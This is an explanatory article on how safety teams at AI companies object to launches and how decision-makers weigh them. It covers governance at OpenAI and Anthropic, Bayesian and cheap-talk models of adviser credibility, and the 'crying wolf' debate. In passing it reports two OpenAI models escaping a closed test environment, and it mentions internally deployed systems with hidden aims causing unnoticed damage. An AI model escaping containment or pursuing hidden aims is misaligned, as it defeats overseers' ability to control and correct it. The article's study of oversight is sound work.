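# When routine objections from internal safety teams stop carrying information

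## Safety teams inside AI companies and how they object

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have safety teams, groups of staff who assess whether a system is safe enough to train, use or release. A safety team gives its assessment to a decision-maker, the executive or board that decides whether to proceed. The team makes an objection when it concludes that the company should stop, delay or change a planned step. An override occurs when the decision-maker goes ahead despite the objection.

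Safety staff work from incomplete evidence about harms that may have no precedent, and they know that a missed danger could be far worse than a needless delay. Such a team may come to object to nearly everything. Its managers would then learn little from any single objection and might have some reason to discount them all. Whether this happens at AI companies, and whether it explains the recorded cases in which safety teams were overridden, depends partly on what the teams do and how much power they have.

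### What a safety team reviews

Much of the work is testing. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, staff run automated tests on every covered model before deployment and compare the results with levels they set in advance. The tests for biological weapons, for example, cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report. A separate Safeguards Report describes how severe harm could occur, what protection exists against each route and how much risk remains.

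At OpenAI, a committee of staff called the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose additional ones or different conditions of release. These options do not include an unconditional refusal, and OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group would therefore usually object by recommending a delay or a condition.

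Outsiders see the decision to release a model to the public, but safety teams may also review changes to a model already on the market, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which let anyone run it) or letting customers train it further.

AI companies usually use a model internally before anyone outside can use it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They argue that internal deployment needs its own review because a company may give an internal system fewer safeguards and wider permissions than a public product, and may use it for AI research, where a system with hidden aims could do damage before anyone noticed. In April 2025 they found that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". That finding is now out of date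 for OpenAI at least. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate safeguards, and the company requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

Training is the earliest point at which a safety team can object. OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Models at the High level must have adequate safeguards before deployment. Models at the Critical level, where a capability could open a wholly new route to severe harm, must also have them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level, for cybersecurity. Later that month, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training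 that rewards a model for successful results, should continue without structured safety documentation. The ideal, it said, is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Advice, veto and approval

A safety team may hold one of three powers over a decision, and the same team may hold different powers over different decisions.

If a safety team can only advise, it states its view and the decision-maker is free to go ahead with the launch. Overriding the team requires no extra procedure.

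A team with a veto can stop a step only by acting. If it says nothing, whether because it saw no danger or because it ran out of time, the work continues.

If the team instead has the power to withhold approval, work cannot proceed until it signs off, so a launch stops whether the team opposes it or is only undecided or overworked. To get past a team with this power or a veto, a decision-maker has to change the rule, appeal to someone more senior or replace the team's members, and each of these leaves more evidence than rejecting advice.

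OpenAI's documents contain examples of more than one of these. The Safety Advisory Group mostly advises, and OpenAI states explicitly that leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". But the group makes the final determination when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. A rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) comes closer to withheld approval. When automated monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule doubt is a reason to stop, which is the opposite of how OpenAI treats a launch recommendation.

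### Who advises and who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI the advisers and the decision-maker are formally separate. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and sends its recommendation, with reasons, to "OpenAI Leadership", the framework's term for the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. It also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, so members may need to object to the person who appointed them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees both and can demand reports and reverse decisions, a power the safety team does not have.

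OpenAI has kept these arrangements since April 2025, despite many changes elsewhere. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, places the Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and refers readers to the older document for details of deployment governance. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. In November it began to host outside assessors, including the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research, as it reported in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

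Anthropic divides the work differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes its structure based on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework. Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who "make the ultimate determination". They share their decisions with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust, an oversight body outside the board, receives the safeguards report and the internal feedback before deployment. Staff can report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer's conduct can go to the board.

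That description fits the policy before version 3. The version that Stelling and colleagues scored still committed Anthropic to pausing training under some conditions. They note that version 3, which Anthropic released while they were writing, dropped the commitments to pause unilaterally. The division of roles may have changed too.

Under the earlier policy, an override would look different at the two companies. At OpenAI it is visible, at least internally, because leadership departs from the group's recommendation and the company has committed to documenting the group's decision and reasoning. At Anthropic, the officer responsible for the safety policy is also one of the two people who decide. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post belongs to the line that makes decisions or the line that challenges them. If an evaluator objects and the officer is unpersuaded, the matter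 may end there, and it would be hard to say afterwards whether anyone overrode the safety team or the team changed its mind.

### What twelve companies have put in writing

OpenAI and Anthropic are better documented than most of their competitors. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They rated how fully the published text met each criterion, as a percentage. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

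Two of the criteria bear on what happens after a safety team objects. The first is a risk committee of the board, which can consider an objection that the chief executive has rejected. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90%. Anthropic scored 25%, because its board receives the relevant reports but has no designated risk committee, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. The second is internal audit, in which staff who are not responsible for the risk check whether the company's risk management works as intended. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, but it was unclear whether its auditors would examine the AI risks themselves or only compliance with procedure.

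Ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or more for setting out in their frameworks how they decide whether to go ahead or stop. But seven scored 10% or less for having functions that can challenge management, and none scored above 50%. In most cases the chief executive keeps wide discretion, and there is little provision for anyone to object.

The scores cover only published commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have a forceful safety team but write little down, or publish an admirable document and ignore it. The scores are best read as a guide to which commitments a safety team could cite if a decision-maker refused to listen.

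### The White House accord

A political agreement now covers some of these structures. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's term for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan that centres on internal controls and independent audits and leaves the industry to regulate itself.

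The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). SpaceX is now named in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

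The deadline for an internal team probably changes little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have people doing this job. The board committee could matter more, since OpenAI was the only one of the six to score above 25% on that point in the twelve-company evaluation. But the published list of commitments doesn't specify what power the new teams will have, so a company could meet the December deadline with a team that can only give advice, which nobody has to answer.

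### Four explanations of an ignored objection

A company's decision to release a model over its safety team's objections could have at least four different causes, so the decision alone does not support the conclusion that the company is reckless or that its safety staff raise false alarms. Several such disputes have become public, and observers tend to treat them as proof of one or the other.

If a safety team objects to safe and dangerous releases alike, a decision-maker learns nothing about the model from its objection. This loss of information is called signal dilution. The team may be sincere, and it may even be right about a particular release, but the decision-maker can't tell that from the objection alone.

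Or the decision-maker may have believed the warning but decided it was too expensive to act on, in which case the objection could have been informative even though it was overruled. When OpenAI tightened the security of its research systems in August 2026, it halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new requirements, with monitoring alone adding roughly 20% to the computation being monitored. A company that expects a competitor to release a similar model next month has another reason to proceed.

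A safety team can also fail because it lacks authority, whatever the quality of its warning. It may have good evidence and make a modest request, but the company may not require anyone to consult it, or its report may stop two levels below the person who decides.

Finally, the decision-maker may have weighed the objection and disagreed. Executives know things that a safety team does not, and evidence about new capabilities can often be read in more than one way. OpenAI's framework allows for such disagreement by making leadership responsible for accepting residual risk. The decision may turn out badly, but an executive who studied the team's evidence and disagreed did not ignore it, unlike one who stopped reading the reports.

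Only the first explanation, that the objections carry no information, is signal dilution. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A team whose warnings no longer carry information might regain influence by objecting less often, while a team without authority would gain nothing from objecting less and might lose the few delays it does obtain. The explanations can also occur together, since an executive facing a costly delay may be quicker to decide that the safety team always complains.

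The evidence in the following sections, from laboratory experiments to the record of AI companies, fits these four explanations, and some of it fits more than one. Classifying a case as signal dilution requires some knowledge of how the same team behaved when the proposed step was safe, in addition to the objection and the override, but public accounts of disputes at AI companies seldom include launches that nobody objected to.

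## How much an objection tells the decision-maker

How much a decision-maker can learn from an objection depends on how often the safety team objects to safe launches and how often it objects to dangerous ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these two rates.

### Two safety teams and 2,000 launches

Suppose 5% of a company's launches are dangerous, meaning they would cause serious harm if launched as planned. This share is the base rate, which is how often launches are dangerous before anyone has given advice. The figures in this example are invented, and a real company could only guess at its own.

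If 5% of launches are dangerous, then 2,000 launches include 100 dangerous ones and 1,900 safe ones. A selective safety team that objects to 80% of the dangerous launches and 10% of the safe ones makes 80 objections to dangerous launches and 190 to safe ones. For an executive who hears this team object, the probability of danger rises from 5% to 29.6%, because 80 of the 270 objections are to dangerous launches. If the team approves, the probability falls to 1.2%, because only 20 of the 1,730 approved launches are dangerous.

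Suppose instead that the company has a routine objector, a team that objects to every dangerous launch and to 95% of the safe ones. It makes 1,905 objections, 100 of them to dangerous launches. An objection from this team raises the probability of danger only from 5% to 5.25%, so the executive learns almost nothing from it.

| Team and message | Dangerous launches | Safe launches | Probability of danger |
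|---|---|---|---|
| Selective team objects | 80 | 190 | 29.6% |
| Selective team approves | 20 | 1,710 | 1.2% |
| Routine objector objects | 100 | 1,805 | 5.25% |
| Routine objector approves | 0 | 95 | 0% |

The general formula follows from the same counting. Let *b* be the base rate, *h* the share of dangerous launches that the team objects to, and *f* the share of safe launches that it objects to. Then *b* × *h* is the share of all launches that are dangerous and draw an objection, and (1 − *b*) × *f* is the share that are safe and draw one. Dividing the first quantity by the sum of the two gives Bayes' rule:

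P(dangerous, given an objection) = (*b* × *h*) ÷ (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The rule is simpler in odds. An objection multiplies the odds of danger by the likelihood ratio, *h* ÷ *f*, which is how many times as often the team objects in dangerous cases as in safe ones. The odds start at 1 to 19. The selective team's likelihood ratio is 8, so its objection raises them to 8 to 19, or 8 chances in 27. The routine objector's ratio is 1.05, close to the ratio of 1 at which an objection would change nothing.

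The routine objector never misses a dangerous launch, while the selective team misses one in five, so the routine objector is better on the measure that safety staff may care about most. Its objections are weak evidence only because it also objects to so many safe launches. The team's sincerity does not affect the formula.

A decision-maker also learns little from a message they were almost certain to receive. *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, uses car advertisements to argue that the expected change in any estimate must be zero, since a buyer who expects an advertisement to raise their opinion of the car should have raised it already. An objection can therefore raise an executive's estimate only if its absence would have lowered it. With the selective team, a 13.5% chance that the estimate rises to 29.6% balances an 86.5% chance that it falls to 1.2%. An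 executive who grew noticeably more worried each time the routine objector spoke would be mistaken, because they would end up worried about nearly every launch without learning anything about most of them.

### Measuring the loss in bits

*A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) explains how to express the value of a test result as a single number, and the method also applies to a safety team. The method starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A launch with a 5% chance of being dangerous has an entropy of 0.286 bits, because the executive is already fairly sure it is safe.

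The average amount by which a message reduces this uncertainty is the mutual information between the message and the state of the launch. To calculate it, one takes each of the four combinations of state (dangerous or safe) and message (objection or approval), works out the following product and adds up the results:

P(state) × P(message, given the state) × log₂ [P(message, given the state) ÷ P(message)]

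The calculation needs only the base rate and the team's two rates of objection, as *Mutual Information as a Performance Measure for Binary Predictors* sets out for medical tests. The selective team provides about 0.089 bits per launch, or 31% of what a perfect adviser could. The routine objector provides about 0.0036 bits per launch, which is a little over 1% of what a perfect adviser could provide and about 1/25 of what the selective team does.

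These figures don't measure how much is at stake. Benish points out that learning whether a patient with even odds of survival has lived gives one bit of information, the same as learning how a coin landed. To decide whether to delay a launch, an executive also needs to know what the delay would cost and what harm it would prevent.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Let *C* be the cost of a delay and *H* the harm that the delay avoids if the launch is dangerous. With a probability of danger *p*, delaying avoids an expected harm of *p* × *H*, so it is worthwhile when

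*p* > *C* ÷ *H*

This assumes that the company uses the delay to fix the problem and that *H* includes harm to people outside the company. An executive who counts only the company's own losses will set the threshold too high.

If the harm is 10 times the cost of a delay, the threshold is 10%. The base rate of 5% is below it, so without advice the company should launch. The selective team's objection raises the probability to 29.6%, which makes delay the better choice. The routine objector's raises it to only 5.25%, so the executive is right to ignore it. Counting the cost of one delay as one unit, over the 2,000 launches the company loses 1,000 units to harm if it launches everything, 470 to delays and missed dangers if it follows the selective team, and 1,905 if it follows the routine objector.

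If the harm is 50 times the loss from a delay, the threshold falls to 2%, and the company should delay unless a team's approval brings the probability of harm below that. An objection from either team therefore doesn't change the executive's decision. Delaying everything loses 2,000 units, following the selective team loses 1,270, and following the routine objector loses 1,905, which is hardly better than having no team.

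At these higher stakes, a team that says "delay" to nearly every launch gives correct advice nearly every time, but its objections are almost uninformative because they don't help anyone tell one launch from another. An executive who shares the team's view of the stakes has little need to hear it again. An executive who thinks the harm is only 10 times the cost of delay will repeatedly override the team, even though both agree that 5% of launches are dangerous. More objections can't settle their disagreement about the threshold for delay, so the team would have to argue about the size of the harm.

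### Biased advisers and the rare approval

*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) works out how far an adviser's preferences can diverge from a decision-maker's before objections stop having any effect. In its model, a policymaker values a project at *p* + *θ*. Here *p* is how much she favours the project from the start, and *θ* is an unknown equally likely to fall anywhere between −*t* and *t*. The adviser can see *θ* but values the project at *a* + *θ*, and objects whenever that sum is negative. The policymaker knows *a*, so after an objection she averages *θ* over all the cases in which the adviser would object. She gives up the project only if *a* is greater than 2*p* − *t*.

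With *p* at 2 and *t* at 10, the cut-off is −6. An adviser at −4 objects to 70% of projects, and the average *θ* among those is −3, enough to outweigh the policymaker's initial 2, so she stops. An adviser at −7 objects to 85%, and the average *θ* is then only −1.5, so she goes ahead. In this model, an adviser can object often and still have influence, but loses all of it at a definite point, here when they object to 80% of projects.

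The same bias makes an approval stronger evidence that a launch is safe. In the classic treatment, *The value of biased information*, the political scientist Randall Calvert (1985) asked how a rational decision-maker should use imperfect advice. Myers (1998) applied his model to three historical foreign policy decisions in *When biased advice is a good thing*. She argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a bad policy in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. A routine objector's approval is unexpected in the same way. It comes in fewer than 5% of launches and lowers the probability of danger from 5% to zero.

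But a surprising message is useful only if it can change the decision. An executive inclined to launch gains nothing from the routine objector's approval, because they would have launched anyway. This is why Calvert concluded that a rational decision-maker should sometimes practice "selective exposure", seeking advice from people who share their leaning. For an executive who wants to launch, the most useful adviser may be someone who usually favors launching but this time objects. The routine objector's approval matters to an executive who would otherwise delay, as in the higher-stakes example.

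Later theory qualifies the case for like-minded advisers. In *When is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?*, Reiche finds that a contrarian adviser, one biased against the decision-maker's default choice, does better when advisers can acquire only coarse information, because the contrarian acquires more of it on average. A contrarian also does better when evidence is verifiable, because they have less reason to hide unfavourable findings. Safety testing at AI companies probably meets both conditions at least partly, so an executive who wants to launch may still be better off with a sceptical safety team than a friendly one.

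Newspaper endorsements provide some evidence that people give more weight to advice that goes against the adviser's known leaning. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, modelled a newspaper that endorses the Democrat when its evidence for that candidate is strong enough, with papers further to the right requiring stronger evidence. In their formula, a Democratic endorsement from a paper one standard deviation to the right should move readers about five times as far as the same endorsement from a paper equally far to the left. They also compared readers' voting intentions before and after endorsements in the 2000 and 2004 American presidential elections, using surveys of 32,014 people. They found that endorsements from extremely biased papers had little or no influence.

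Individual newspapers fit the pattern. According to *Endorsements matter but voters are wise to media bias* (2011), a Brown University summary of the research, the Denver Post endorsed Al Gore when the model had put the probability of that at 35%, and the Chicago Sun-Times endorsed George W. Bush when the model had put the probability of a Gore endorsement at 58%. Each endorsement moved about 3% of the newspaper's readers, while the Dallas Morning News endorsement moved less than 1%. The surprises were mild, the effects were small, and each voter had far less at stake than an executive deciding on a launch, so the study better supports the direction of the effect the theory predicts than its size.

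The routine objector's rare approval is also weaker evidence of safety than the table suggests. It proves that a launch is safe only because the example assumes the team catches every dangerous launch. If the team caught 99% of them, about 1% of the launches it approved would be dangerous, much like the selective team's. If it caught 95%, the same rate at which it objects to safe launches, its approvals would carry no information. The same is true of a team that approves one launch in twenty because it is tired or because someone senior has pressured it, so the executive needs to know why the team approved.

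### Severity grades

A team that feels bound to object to almost everything can still be informative if it says how serious each objection is. Suppose the routine objector still objects to the same 1,905 launches but marks each objection as minor or severe, and it marks 80% of the dangerous launches and 10% of the safe ones as severe. The probability of danger is then 29.6% after a severe objection, the same as after an objection from the selective team, and 1.2% after a minor one. The information rises from 0.0036 bits to about 0.090, slightly more than the selective team provides.

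The gain comes from evidence the team already had but left out of a yes-or-no answer. Knight and Chiang make the same point about newspaper endorsements, from which readers learn only that the evidence fell on one side of the newspaper's threshold. They cite earlier theory in which fully rational voters can correct for the bias in a report on a continuous scale but may still be swayed by a coarse one. An executive who knows that a safety team tends to double its estimates can halve a reported 10%, but has no comparable correction for "we object".

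Severity grades help only while the team uses them selectively. If it marks 95% of safe launches as severe, the decision-maker again learns little from its objections. Conditions of release can also indicate how serious an objection is, and the choices open to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, from more testing to different terms of release, already form a rough scale.

### What counts as a false alarm

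A false alarm is an objection to a step that was in fact safe. People often use the term for any warning that isn't followed by a disaster, but that much larger category includes cases where the company heeded the warning and fixed the problem, or ignored it and was lucky. The worked example treats a dangerous launch as certain to do harm, but many real dangers depend on chance. Releasing a model that could help a competent terrorist is unsafe even if the model does no damage for years because no competent terrorist tries to use it.

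Suppose a safety team is right to say that a launch has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Then 95% of such launches will cause no harm. Each harmless launch is some evidence for a sceptic who thinks the true risk is zero, but it raises the odds in the sceptic's favour by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. This is the same low ratio as the routine objector's. Even if the team's 5% estimate were correct every time, there would be about an even chance of 13 launches in a row passing without incident. The chance of such a run falls below 5% only at 59 launches.

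A warning can be a false alarm without being a mistake. Benish describes a patient whose probability of cancer rises from 5% to 30% after a screening test, then falls to 1% after a more definitive one. The screening test moved the estimate the wrong way, but Benish sees no reason to call its result an error, because it correctly placed the patient in a group in which 30% have cancer. Similarly, about 70% of the selective team's objections are false alarms, but the executive should still act on every one at either level of stakes.

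The delay threshold also determines how many false alarms are tolerable. If the harm is 10 times as bad as a delay, heeding a team is better than ignoring it as long as the team raises fewer than nine false alarms for each danger it catches. At 50 times, the limit is 49. The selective team raises about 2.4, which is within both limits. The routine objector raises about 18, which is too many at 10 times but acceptable at 50. These limits describe how people should respond to a run of false alarms, and they may respond differently in practice.

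### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

People now use "crying wolf" for any alarm that seems to come to nothing, though the boy in the fable was lying. Critics have accused AI safety advocates of it for several years. They did so again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety since 2023.

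Jones (2026) makes the charge most directly in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug. He says people in the industry have spent years warning of mass unemployment, unimaginable risks and loss of control, that none of this has happened, and that the public no longer knows what to believe. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI is already doing harm and that some of what Coxon says is true, but thinks a constant focus on extinction has made matters worse.

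Defenders reply that critics seldom cite a dated prediction that a particular model would cause a catastrophe. Most prominent warnings give probabilities over long periods. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak about the risks, put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, so he thought one probably would not happen. The decade Hubinger spoke of has barely begun. Jones's list of failures also includes Bill Gates's promise to end spam and Elon Musk's forecast of a man on Mars, which were boasts, not warnings. Loss of control is also no longer purely hypothetical, since Lichtenberg reports that two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment in the summer of 2026.

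The defenders have the stronger argument about outcomes, since a few years without a disaster are weak evidence against a risk of 10% a decade. The critics have a better case against some policy proposals. A few advocates wanted strict controls on models trained with as little as 10²³ computing operations, a level that freely available models had already passed without disaster. An audience could fairly conclude that these advocates had set the threshold too low, even though proposing a precaution is not the same as predicting a disaster.

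The harder disagreement is about which way the people giving warnings are biased. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies flood public debate with warnings about potential future risks as a defence against regulation. If so, they would issue them whether or not the danger was real, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Defenders of the warnings say that employees whose pay depends on AI's success are speaking against their own interest, which by Calvert's reasoning should make their warnings stronger evidence. Kayser-Bril's argument fits a chief executive's speech about distant risks better than a researcher's resignation or a safety team's request that its own company delay a product.

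Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Coxon's warning came last and drew the most attention, so public reaction doesn't show that repetition has weakened the warnings' effect. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, because opposition to data centres had already turned the public against the industry, and to people's tendency to believe what they hear repeatedly. These reasons might explain the attention Coxon received, but they don't make him more likely to be right.

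The Pentagon was not neutral when it rejected the warning, because it was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on military use of the company's models. By then it had also moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

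## Cheap talk and the adviser's reputation

The selective team and the routine objector each object at a fixed rate, but a real safety team chooses when to object and knows that the decision-maker will allow for its leanings. Economists study such exchanges as cheap talk, which is advice that takes no money or effort to give, that the listener cannot verify and that binds nobody. In their models, a safety team can have reasons to object too often or too rarely. If it wants more caution than its managers do, it may object so readily that they learn little from its objections. If it is afraid of looking alarmist, it may keep quiet about a danger it believes is real.

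### A team that wants slightly more caution

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a single exchange between a sender who has information and a receiver whose action affects both. In the simplest version, the danger of a launch lies anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the safety team sees the danger. The decision-maker sets a level of precaution and wants it to equal the danger, while the team wants it higher by a fixed amount *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the precaution it wants and the precaution chosen. Lecture notes from Columbia University use the same case to teach the model.

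The team has an incentive to report more danger than it sees. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the decision-maker believes every report. A team that sees a danger of 0.3 would then report 0.4 to get the precaution it wants. The decision-maker knows *b* and would learn to subtract 0.1, so the team would start reporting 0.5. Each larger discount would lead the team to exaggerate more.

Vague messages are more stable. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side could gain by changing alone. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible danger into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the danger falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, and the theorem stands. If there are two messages, an all-clear below some threshold *x*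 and an alarm above it, the threshold can be derived in two steps.

After an all-clear, the decision-maker knows only that the danger lies between 0 and *x*, so they set precaution at the average, *x* ÷ 2. After an alarm, they know only that it lies between *x* and 1, so they set precaution at (1 + *x*) ÷ 2.

When the danger is exactly *x*, the team must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would move the threshold. It wants precaution of *x* + *b*, so that value has to lie halfway between the two levels on offer:

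*x* + *b* = ¼ + *x* ÷ 2, which gives *x* = ½ − 2*b*

| Team's bias *b* | Share of cases that draw an alarm | Precaution after an alarm | Precaution after an all-clear | Cut in the decision-maker's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 0.70 | 0.20 | 72% |
| 0.10 | 70% | 0.65 | 0.15 | 63% |
| 0.15 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 48% |
| 0.20 | 90% | 0.55 | 0.05 | 27% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.50 | none given | 0% |

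Without any advice, the decision-maker would set precaution at 0.5. At a bias of 0.2, an alarm raises that only to 0.55, while the rare all-clear cuts it to 0.05. Once the bias reaches a quarter of the scale, the threshold would be at or below zero, so the team would raise the alarm whatever it saw. It could then say nothing credible, even though both sides still agree that more dangerous launches need more precaution.

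A team with a smaller bias can use more than two grades. Three become possible when *b* is below 1/12. When *b* is 0.05, the divisions fall at about 0.13 and 0.47, so the top grade covers 53% of all cases. The grades are always narrowest at the safe end because a cautious team has least reason to exaggerate there. A decision-maker could therefore distinguish among mild dangers better than among serious ones, which is probably the reverse of what they need.

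The team also loses from this. If it could commit in advance to reporting the exact danger, precaution would always be lower than the team wants by *b*, but the team would avoid the large errors caused by vague messages. Both sides would do better on average. Once the team has seen a particular danger, though, it is tempted to exaggerate, and the decision-maker knows this.

Even a team with a tiny bias can end up with no influence. If the decision-maker ignores everything the team says, the team has no reason to choose its words carefully, and if it speaks carelessly, the decision-maker is right to ignore it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Once the two sides are in one, neither can get out by behaving better on its own.

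### How two objections can use up a reviewer's credibility

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the decision-maker knows how biased the team is, but a manager working with a new reviewer usually does not and has to judge the reviewer's bias from their record.

Suppose a manager thinks a reviewer is equally likely to object every time or to be selective and object in only 13.5% of cases, like the selective team in the earlier example. If the reviewer objects to the first launch, the probability that the reviewer is selective falls from 50% to 0.135 ÷ 1.135, or about 12%, because a selective reviewer was much less likely to object. A second objection lowers it to under 2%, before the manager has seen the outcome of either launch.

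The lost credibility affects the manager's next decision. With a base rate of 5%, the first objection raises their estimate of danger only to 7.9%, compared with 29.6% if they were sure the reviewer was selective. Since 7.9% is below the earlier 10% threshold for a delay, the manager launches. Greater initial trust postpones this only briefly. A manager who starts out 90% confident that the reviewer is selective puts the danger at 18.5% after the first objection and delays, but puts it at 8.5% after the second and launches.

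This arithmetic depends on strong assumptions. The manager considers only two kinds of reviewer, knows how often the selective reviewer objects, treats the launches as unrelated and doesn't read the reasons behind an objection. Because the constant objector never approves anything, a single approval restores the manager's trust completely. Real reputations recover more slowly, since a manager may suspect that a biased reviewer approved something trivial to seem impartial.

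The assumption about the base rate matters most for AI companies. If a new generation of models made half of all launches dangerous, a selective reviewer would object to 45% of launches. After two objections in a row, the chance that the reviewer was selective would be 17%, nearly ten times as high as before. A manager who had not noticed the change would blame the reviewer for objections that the dangerous launches had caused.

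Outcomes help less than one might expect, because even a correct objection does not prove that the reviewer is selective. If the reviewer objects to the first launch and it turns out to have been safe, the probability that the reviewer is selective falls from 50% to 9%. If the launch turns out to have been dangerous, the probability still falls, to 44%, because a selective reviewer objects to only 80% of dangerous launches and a constant objector objects to all of them.

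### Building credibility and spending it

The reviewers in that example do not think about their reputations, but the adviser in Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) does. According to the summary in *Honestly Dishonest*, a later paper on persuasion over time, this adviser is either a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The listener cannot tell which and has to judge by the adviser's conduct. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate, valuable information, so a long record of being right about trivial matters does little to build credibility.

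An enemy therefore has a reason to tell the truth for a while, because each honest report preserves their influence for later, even though they lose something now. Eventually a decision matters more to them than all their remaining influence, so they mislead the listener and give up their reputation. Suppose a reviewer secretly wants to stop a company's flagship project for reasons unrelated to safety. If they gain 10 units by stopping it and lose 1 with each honest review of a lesser launch, they would write up to nine honest reviews so that the company believes a misleading one about the flagship.

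When a safety team that has approved nine products objects to the flagship, its record makes the objection more credible to a manager. But a patient adviser who was hostile to the company would have approved the same nine products to earn that credibility. Outright hostility is presumably rare on safety teams. It is easier to imagine a reviewer who opposes a whole line of research and saves their credibility to use against it.

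In Sobel's model, an enemy can exploit its reputation only once. In the later *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020), an adviser can exploit its reputation, rebuild it and exploit it again. Advisers in this model differ in how much they dislike lying, and even the most scrupulous one sometimes lies, so a lie doesn't prove bad character. By the same reasoning, one exaggerated warning would not destroy a safety team's credibility, provided managers accept that honest teams sometimes exaggerate too.

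### Honest advisers who keep quiet

Sobel assumed that an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants will tell the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, dropped that assumption and found that such an adviser may withhold true advice solely to keep influence over later decisions.

His model has two rounds. In each, a launch is dangerous or safe with equal probability, and the adviser has evidence that is right, say, three times out of four. The decision-maker chooses a level of precaution equal to their estimate of the danger. The adviser may be honest or may be an alarmist who always wants as much precaution as possible. After each round the truth comes out and the decision-maker revises their opinion of the adviser. (Morris's own examples include a social scientist who opposes affirmative action and fears that people will think her racist.)

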